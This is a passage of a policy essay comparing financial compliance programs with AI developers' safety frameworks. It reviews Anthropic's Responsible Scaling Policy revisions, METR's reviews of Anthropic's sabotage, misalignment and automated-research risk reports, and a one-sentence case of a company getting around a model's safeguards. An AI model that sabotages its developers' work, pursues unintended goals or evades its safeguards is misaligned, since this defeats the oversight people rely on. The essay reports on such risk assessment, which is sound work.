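Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued that this lack of evidence should worry anyone who rewards firms for having compliance programs. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) compares regulation to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, so they settle some of its meaning later, and the party with the most at stake will try to settle it in its own favor. A law that requires an effective or reasonably designed program leaves much of its meaning open. Firms settle much of that meaning as they carry out the law, with help from lawyers and consultants who earn money from compliance work.

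Firms have an incentive to adopt a code of conduct and an online training course because these cost little and do not interfere with profitable business. If prosecutors or judges then reduce a firm's penalty for having them, the firm gets the legal benefit of a compliance program without changing its conduct. Krawiec argues that this harms the public because misconduct goes insufficiently punished and firms spend money on programs that do not prevent it.

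In *Working Law* (2016), a book on American employers and civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how courts can come to accept such symbols. The law prohibited discrimination but barely specified what employers had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with antidiscrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. As these became common, judges began to regard them as what a responsible employer does, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. Judges often gave employers credit for these measures without examining whether they worked.

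Since 1998 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to defend some harassment suits by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use their procedures. Having a complaint procedure makes this defense much easier. If an employee did not use the procedure because colleagues who had complained were later pushed out, the employee may have trouble proving that it was a sham.

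Financial supervisors have made similar mistakes, as the OCC did when it lifted its first order against HSBC. That case and TD's nominal monitoring of Zelle payments prove that large firms' programs can be partly cosmetic and can fool experienced supervisors. Enforcement cases are selected from the worst programs, however, so these two are not evidence that most programs are cosmetic. Edelman's evidence is also about judges, who hear a single dispute and depend on what the two sides present, whereas an examiner can ask for records, interview staff and return in two years. A purely cosmetic program is riskier when regulators check how a written policy is applied, as the SEC did in the Ares case.

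### When firms follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether a firm's promise to police itself predicts its conduct. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of the plants had committed to auditing themselves and disclosing violations to the EPA, and Short and Toffel examined which of these then improved their compliance.

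Plants were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

The results on inspections and threats can both hold, because regular inspection makes it riskier for a plant to ignore its commitment, while an explicit threat affects which plants commit and why. A plant that promises to audit itself only because it is about to be punished may do the minimum. Managers who volunteered probably meant to improve and could use the prospect of inspections to persuade their colleagues. However, threats and voluntary commitments were not randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect the plants' prior attitudes.

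Regulators often respond to serious misconduct by ordering the firm to build a better compliance program. The finding about poor compliers implies that such a firm is among the least likely to make one work unaided. HSBC, for example, had to start a second repair of its program less than ten years after the first.

Other work on pollution suggests that programs need both willing managers and outside pressure. Robert Kagan and colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They sorted managers by attitude, from "true believers", who looked for ways to do more than the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. Mills with more committed managers polluted less. But that commitment came partly from outside pressure. Coglianese and Nash note that some companies now known as environmental leaders had first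 been the targets of major enforcement actions, which made their managers take environmental issues seriously.

The EPA set a goal for cleaner water in the Charles River in Boston and encouraged local organizations to manage their pollution better. The water improved, and Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson concluded that inspections and enforcement actions, which the agency had increased to meet the goal, played a major role. A regulator that credited the improvement to better management alone might have cut the inspections that helped produce it.

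Inspection must produce accurate information to have this effect. The plants in the Gujarat experiment already had yearly audits, but they cut their pollution only when auditors reported more truthfully.

### How firm the evidence is

Inspection has the strongest support. In the studies of both advisers and thrifts, firms behaved worse when oversight weakened, even though the studies cover different industries almost thirty years apart, measure different outcomes and have different weaknesses. Coincidence or data error is very unlikely to explain both results. The studies do not show how many examinations a regulator needs, or whether inspection prevents well-hidden fraud as effectively as it discourages careless advice and risky loans.

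The evidence that requiring a program changes conduct is moderately good for toxic chemicals and indirect for finance. Bennear's result is good evidence that planning mandates can work. But the factories she studied could save money by following their plans, and a mandate probably achieves less when firms lose money by complying, as banks usually do when they monitor more transactions.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a program improves a firm's conduct regardless of who runs it. Studies find a modest average benefit, and some of it is probably due to managers who would have behaved well anyway. The studies also do not isolate the effect of any particular part of the financial mandates, such as the annual review, the chief executive's certification or the named compliance officer. A legislator who copies those parts is relying more on regulators' experience and common sense than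 on measured results.

The cosmetic compliance argument and the favorable studies are compatible, since they mostly describe firms under different conditions. Programs seem to change behavior most where managers want them to work and expect someone competent to check. The evidence is weakest for laws that require firms to write a program but give the regulator few inspectors.

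## What the financial record predicts for AI safety policies

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York and Illinois have not started enforcing their laws, so nobody can yet measure how mandatory frameworks affect AI developers' conduct. Financial regulators have almost forty years of experience with a similar duty. That experience supports five predictions about AI frameworks, though frontier AI differs from finance in ways that make some of them more likely to hold and others less likely.

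### How frontier AI differs from finance

Most financial compliance programs aim to prevent breaches of existing laws, while AI frameworks deal with harms for which there are few settled rules. The closest financial precedents are therefore the market access rule and Regulation SCI, which require firms to limit a risk. The cases against Knight Capital and the New York Stock Exchange are better guides for AI frameworks than the one against Marathon.

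The AI laws also cover far fewer firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, while the SEC's examiners are responsible for more than 34,000 firms and other registrants. Financial violations are frequent and mostly small, so regulators can learn from many cases what a good program looks like. The harms that the AI laws address are rare and may be irreversible. TD Bank could rebuild its program after pleading guilty, but an AI developer that rebuilt its program after an attack with a biological weapon could not undo the attack.

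AI risk is hard to measure. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues wrote that there were no best practices yet for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and that a rigorous science of such tests was still far off. Banks cannot measure the laundering they prevent either, but they have a much better idea of what laundering looks like. One advantage in AI is that an outside tester can attack a model's safeguards thousands of times without hurting anyone, and can repeat the same attacks after the developer has fixed the safeguards.

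Finally, models change quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks that autumn. Smaller changes are even more frequent. Ball (2025) noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were already making incremental updates to their models' weights almost every week.

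The table lists the five predictions for the next few years. The percentages are rough judgments.

| Prediction | What makes it more likely in AI | What makes it less likely in AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks will have similar structure and wording | Developers can read one another's frameworks | Developers have the expertise to write their own | High (90%) |
| Promises will become vaguer where the law penalizes only broken ones | Developers cannot be sure how well a safeguard will work | Frameworks are public, and the state fines are small | Moderate (65%) |
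| Safety resources will lag behind growth at most large developers | The companies grow much faster than banks | Some safety work makes the product better | Moderate (70%) |
| Annual reviews will become routine unless an outsider reads them | Models change many times between reviews | One office could read every developer's review | High (85%) |
| US regulators will define adequacy in detail only after a serious failure | There are few settled rules to start from | Testers can expose weak safeguards before anyone is hurt | Moderate (55%) |

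### Shared templates

Financial firms had good reasons to copy each other's programs. A ready-made manual cost less than $1,000, and a regulator has trouble singling out a firm that does what its competitors do. Edelman found that judges came to accept employers' antidiscrimination procedures partly because so many employers had them.

AI law encourages copying too. The three state laws list the same ten subjects, and a framework has to address recognized standards. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives two examples of these standards: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Developers have also borrowed from other fields. According to Schuett and colleagues, Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

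Unlike a small investment adviser, an AI developer does not need to buy a manual, because it employs people who can write one. But it can read its competitors' frameworks for free, which advisers generally cannot do. AI developers' frameworks are therefore very likely to use similar headings and vocabulary. Their safeguards may continue to differ, since the companies sell different products and disagree about the risks.

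Similar frameworks would be easier to compare. If eight documents have the same layout, a reader can quickly spot an unusually lenient threshold. The danger is that every developer's framework will overlook the same risk, which comparing them would not reveal. General standards may not fill such a gap, as the New York Stock Exchange's auction failure suggests.

A regulator could also use the best frameworks to raise the standard for every developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government draw on developers' published commitments when it updates minimum standards. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the government could then require more of its competitors. A leading developer might welcome that, but one worried about the cost would have a reason not to disclose its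 best safeguards.

### Vaguer promises

The state laws penalize companies for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones, so a company lawyer might replace a specific number with "safeguards appropriate to the risk", a commitment that would be very hard to prove broken. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply with SB 53 while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks.

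The financial cases support this prediction less directly than they might seem. The SEC can penalize a vague policy, as it did when Ares left its compliance staff to decide whom to question, so an adviser gains little by being vague. Better evidence comes from documents that regulators did not hold to a design standard. Promontory, for instance, dropped the term "potential violations" from its reports on Standard Chartered's payments after the bank's lawyers objected. Companies are likely to soften their language when precise words could be used against them but vague ones could not.

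AI risk is hard to measure, which makes vague policies more likely and sometimes more reasonable. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of requests in a test may do worse against users who invent new techniques, so even a careful developer may not want to promise a figure. SB 53 also allows for caution. It exempts misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and it lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

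The fines alone, however, are too small to explain much of developers' behavior. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company it applies to. Developers probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, and they would get some bad publicity if they suddenly removed the numbers from their frameworks. New York will require detail, and companies that signed the EU code must justify their criteria to the AI Office. Developers subject only to the American laws are the most likely to write vague frameworks.

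A developer could also keep its promises firm but test its models less thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. They were discussing which companies a statute should cover, but the same incentive exists when a developer's own framework requires expensive safeguards above a certain threshold. TD Bank similarly saved money by not examining the transactions its software ignored. A reader could detect a vaguer promise by comparing two versions of a framework, but would need access to the company to detect weaker testing.

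### Safety budgets

TD, HSBC and some of the advisers that SEC examiners visited let compliance fall behind the rest of the business. Each firm's savings showed up in that year's accounts, but the costs came later or fell on somebody else.

AI developers have the same incentive. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make them underinvest in safety, especially if they believe that the first company to build a much more capable system will win the whole market. The companies are also growing faster than any bank, so a safety budget can rise every year and still lag behind the company's growth. Their safety teams compete with the teams building new models for computing power and skilled researchers.

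Automation could widen the gap if AI speeds up building models more than testing them, because each tester would then have more to check. ARI singles out automated AI research as the capability most likely to let development outpace a fixed cycle of reviews. AI can also speed up testing, so the gap may not widen.

Some safety work pays for itself, which was rarely true of TD's monitoring. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not leak their data, but they pay less for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. A strict filter may also annoy biologists with legitimate questions. Spending to reduce the risks that the state laws cover is therefore more likely to lag than spending on reliability.

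At least one large developer will very likely underspend in this way. It is less certain that most will, partly because outsiders may have trouble telling. FinCEN could compare TD's spending with that of similar banks, but an AI regulator would have only a few companies to compare, and they might all define safety spending differently. The ten subjects in the state laws do not include the budget, so a regulator would have to ask, as federal prosecutors do when they judge a compliance program, whether the people responsible have enough resources and authority.

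### Annual reviews

Knight's reviews missed its most serious gaps, and some advisers could not prove they had done theirs. SB 53 requires no written record of the yearly review, so a developer could do as little as Knight or those advisers did.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, expect the same problem in AI. They warn that without continuing oversight, companies may just "go through the motions" when they produce the required plans. As an example of what outside review might add, they cite a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night in 2018. They suggest that if a regulator or auditor had reviewed the company's safety plan, it might have recommended more testing at night.

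*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, based its principles on "trust but verify". The outside audits that lawmakers dropped from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

A yearly review is less useful in AI than in finance because AI develops so quickly. At Google DeepMind's pace in autumn 2026, a developer would release about 30 models between reviews. The developer will have made the important decisions before the next review, so the assessments published with each new model matter more. Those can become routine too, particularly if a team has to write one every two weeks.

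Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found and how it tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new way of using an old model. This would prevent a developer from avoiding disclosure by describing a large change as a small one.

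The SEC can examine only a fraction of advisers each year, but there are few large AI developers, so one office could read every developer's review and question the people who wrote it. That would make the reviews harder to neglect, though TD's delays suggest it would not guarantee that anyone acted on them.

### A definition of adequacy

Financial regulators have sometimes acted before a disaster, as the SEC did when it proposed its 2003 compliance rules and when it penalized Marathon. But they have often worked out the details afterward. The SEC did not explain in a published case which controls the market access rule required of a broker like Knight until after Knight's router failed.

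AI regulators have even less to start from. Some American decisions already resemble enforcement without a published standard. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the order followed a tip from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

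A regulator can build a standard out of individual decisions, as the SEC has done, but it has to publish its reasons. Otherwise, a developer learns that one model was unacceptable but not what would have been acceptable.

The main reason to expect better results than the financial record suggests is that AI safeguards are easy to test. A tester who gets past a safeguard reveals a weakness before anyone is hurt, and regulators could learn from many such discoveries, as the SEC learns from small violations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the largest companies do not all oppose national rules. The EU already requires signatories of its code to keep risks acceptable, and the AI Office could define "acceptable" more precisely through its decisions. In the United States, a detailed standard is slightly more likely than not to come only after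 a serious failure.

Waiting for a failure before writing a standard would do more harm in AI than in finance. Knight's accident nearly destroyed one company, and other brokers could then check their own routers. An AI failure might kill many people before regulators learned anything from it. A standard written in response might also be too specific to that failure, as Knight's fixes were after its smaller accident in 2011.

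### Principles, rules and plans

Most scholars who have studied the question would let developers write much of their own safety policy. They disagree more about what the government should do next.

Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation. A fixed rule, which they compare to a guardrail, works when the regulator knows in advance where the danger is. AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that, so they prefer a "leash", which requires the company to keep looking for risks and controlling them. Besides Bennear's study of toxic chemicals, they cite a fall in foodborne illness after food companies had to plan their safety controls.

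They would adjust the duty to the danger and the company's record. For example, a company whose system had already leaked sensitive data might have to monitor that system more often or get a regulator's approval for its plan. They also accept specific rules for well-understood problems, such as a requirement that a chatbot offer a crisis hotline when a user asks how to self-harm. The market access rule has a similar design.

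Schuett and colleagues also start with broad duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, but expect the law to become more specific as regulators learn. Their case depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public's.
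- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- The companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, they say, it might be better to start with more rules. US nuclear regulation, for example, began with detailed rules and later moved toward principles.

The financial cases test the assumption about regulators' judgment most directly. Examiners identified many of the weaknesses at HSBC and TD, which supports the assumption, but their agencies took years to act on them. Schuett and colleagues would therefore need all three parts of their proposal: broad principles, close oversight and a rapid increase in the government's expertise. The American state laws contain many specific disclosure duties, which Schuett and colleagues thought were ready to become rules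 because it was already possible to specify what developers should report. But the laws lack the principle that was supposed to accompany those rules, a general duty to keep risks acceptable.

Supporters of the state laws think disclosure is enough for now. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, and that reports from developers will help lawmakers write better rules later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also argues that the first goal of regulation must be to produce evidence, and that governments can impose duties to document and report without waiting to understand the risks. But a regulator that can't question a developer's tests may collect a lot of poor evidence.

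### Regulating the company and staying close to it

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the separate question of whether the law should apply to particular models or to the companies that build them. Most AI laws identify powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. That measure became less reliable when OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, because they performed better by using more computing for each answer. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold.

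They would instead cover any company that spends a large amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. The law could then deal with dangers not tied to any one model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen research secret. Their main precedent is finance, because they think AI is more like banking than like drug manufacturing. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

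This approach fits the financial record well. TD's problem was its budget, and Knight's was that nobody in the organization put the relevant facts together. A test of one product would have missed both problems. The approach's main weakness is that a small company might eventually be able to build a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer.

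Other scholars want officials to watch these companies continuously. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should give officials broad discretion and broad powers to demand information only where no other form of regulation would work, and that frontier AI meets this test. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. ARI proposes a standing team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The team would examine each developer's practices while other officials tested its models, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability but not whether the company skipped its own evaluations.

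Such supervision is affordable because there are few developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve gave each of the eight largest bank groups its own team of 15 to 20 people. Teams of that size for eight AI developers would total 120 to 160 people, though the government would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

Officials who spend years with one company may also adopt its views or hope to work there. Governments can rotate them between companies and make them wait before working for one, but much of their work would still be confidential, so the public would have trouble judging it. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that developers instead buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government, and Ball proposes a voluntary version in which developers receive some protection from lawsuits. Both proposals would ease the shortage of government experts,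 but a private regulator that depends on developers' fees could face the same pressure as Promontory.

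## How AI developers' own safety policies have held up so far

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. No law required these policies, so they are an early test of how developers treat safety rules they write for themselves.

The test is most informative for Anthropic. It publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions of its safety policy, and since 2025 it has let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read unpublished material and criticize it publicly. This openness also exposes more of Anthropic's mistakes, so a company with fewer known problems has not necessarily behaved better.

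### The promise Anthropic made conditional

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, and left level 4 and above largely undefined until it understood the dangers better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

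Anthropic replaced that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave several reasons, including that its tests often could not show whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are usually available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic also said that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

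Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

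| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and releasing dangerous models | Only with safeguards that keep risks acceptable | The company's own planned safeguards, and stronger ones if competitors adopt them too | Acting alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Levels 4 and above, mostly undefined | Public goals on which Anthropic grades itself | One company may be unable to meet the higher levels |
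| Safeguards against known types of chemical and biological weapon | Level 3 protections | The same or stronger | Level 3 proved feasible |
| Reports on overall risk | One early version, in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances | The early version was useful inside and outside the company |

The first two changes loosened the policy, and the last tightened it. The company gave up a promise about results and offered more information instead.

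Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. One firm's caution can move a danger elsewhere without removing it, as happens with strict and lax banks. But a bank cannot tell its regulator that it will monitor more transactions once its competitors do, because the law gives every bank the same duty. Anthropic had no such law to rely on. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the unconditional promise before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise at great expense.

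The company considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That was probably better for the public, because fewer people are misled when a company openly weakens a promise than when it keeps the promise in name only.

The revision also moved the policy from rules toward a principle. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer should now "make a strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, rather than apply a fixed set of safeguards at each level. Like "reasonably designed", this standard adapts easily but does not specify how much is enough. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

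Anthropic now revises the policy much more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and another five between February and July 2026, according to the list on its policy page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Frequent revision makes sense when models change every few weeks, but it makes successive reports harder to compare.

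### ARI's charge against the three leaders

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that within two years all three leading developers "walked back or worked around" safety promises they had made, and that no outside standard prevented this.

Critics are right that Anthropic walked back its old promise, as the company has itself explained why it can no longer make it. Anthropic replies that its new commitments are difficult but achievable, and that the public now gets more information. Whether this is a fair trade depends partly on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise, which nobody can know.

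ARI wants binding federal standards, and its article does not establish the charge against OpenAI or Google because it does not name the incidents behind the claim. Elsewhere in the article, ARI writes only that developers have "allegedly reinterpreted" requirements they set for themselves. To prove either charge, a critic would need to identify the original commitment, the later text or conduct, and the company's explanation.

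ARI has a stronger case about the lack of an outside standard. The state laws let a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. These laws may not even cover Anthropic's most important document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and says that separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, address legal requirements such as SB 53's.

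If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, California could penalize Anthropic for violating it but not for missing a goal in the more ambitious policy. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to both. Keeping two documents can be legitimate, since it lets a company set difficult goals without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the state may then be unable to enforce everything in the company's best-known safety policy.

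Other developers have also allowed outside evaluation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in METR's pilot assessment, in February and March 2026, of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. xAI did not take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

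### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report, Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that they might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without the redactions. In March 2026, it reviewed another sabotage report and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

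The next review was much more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic had reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Finally, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

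METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer needs to examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because Anthropic had reached a reasonable answer by a method that might have failed with the next model. Knight Capital's reviews of its own controls had a similar weakness.

Anthropic's influence over these reviews has varied. For a test of its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) reported that it wrote the first summary and that Anthropic could then edit it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's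 Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. They based the review solely on the company's internal report.

These powers resemble the ones Standard Chartered used to soften Promontory's reports, with two important differences. Promontory had a lucrative contract to protect, while METR was not paid for the Mythos test or its later work at Anthropic. METR also tells readers what rights the company had, and it published both the original and updated versions of its May review, with an appendix on the differences. New York required much the same openness from bank consultants after its case against Deloitte. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which could discourage it from being too harsh.

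### What the August report left out

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026 and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous content. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons.

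The gap Anthropic disclosed is the closest parallel to the failures at banks, and resembles the monitoring scenario that TD left switched off for years. In both cases a control existed on paper but did not fully work, and the firm's routine checks did not catch this promptly. But Anthropic found its gap much sooner and published it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, had been skeptical of the reports but changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected the company to reveal them all.

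The report's section on automated research was more contentious. Under Anthropic's policy, a model would meet the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of progress would also meet it. For progress to qualify, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

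Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since researchers also have to wait for training runs and some of their ideas fail.

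In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

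The public statement was true as a summary of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading about how close the company was to an important threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. TD's statement to the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle payments was also true but misleading. But Anthropic gave its reviewer the fuller version, while TD did not give its regulator one.

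In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

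### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's review was part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

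METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each became available to most employees. This matters because a model can help build its successor for some time before the public hears of it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the public evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that adding other developers' models lowered the estimate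 to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason not to measure research progress by researchers' own estimates of their productivity.

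Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

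Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. This concern is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the policy is meant to reduce. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them were necessary. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

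Financial supervision partly addresses this problem because bank examiners read confidential files and can order changes. METR could read many of the files but could not order changes, and government officials may not have seen what Anthropic removed.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It filed the required *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. The amendments show how quickly its public position changed.

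| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement or METR's finding |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds that the August report understated the acceleration |
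| November 9 | Anthropic reports that its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not appear to meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| November 10 | It tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the first concerned a single model, while Anthropic based the second on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy permits the company to rely on expectations, since it only has to "observe or expect" the doubling.

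A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over, so a company that waits for the scores will take its precautions late. The SEC used similar reasoning when it made weak compliance programs a violation in themselves. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

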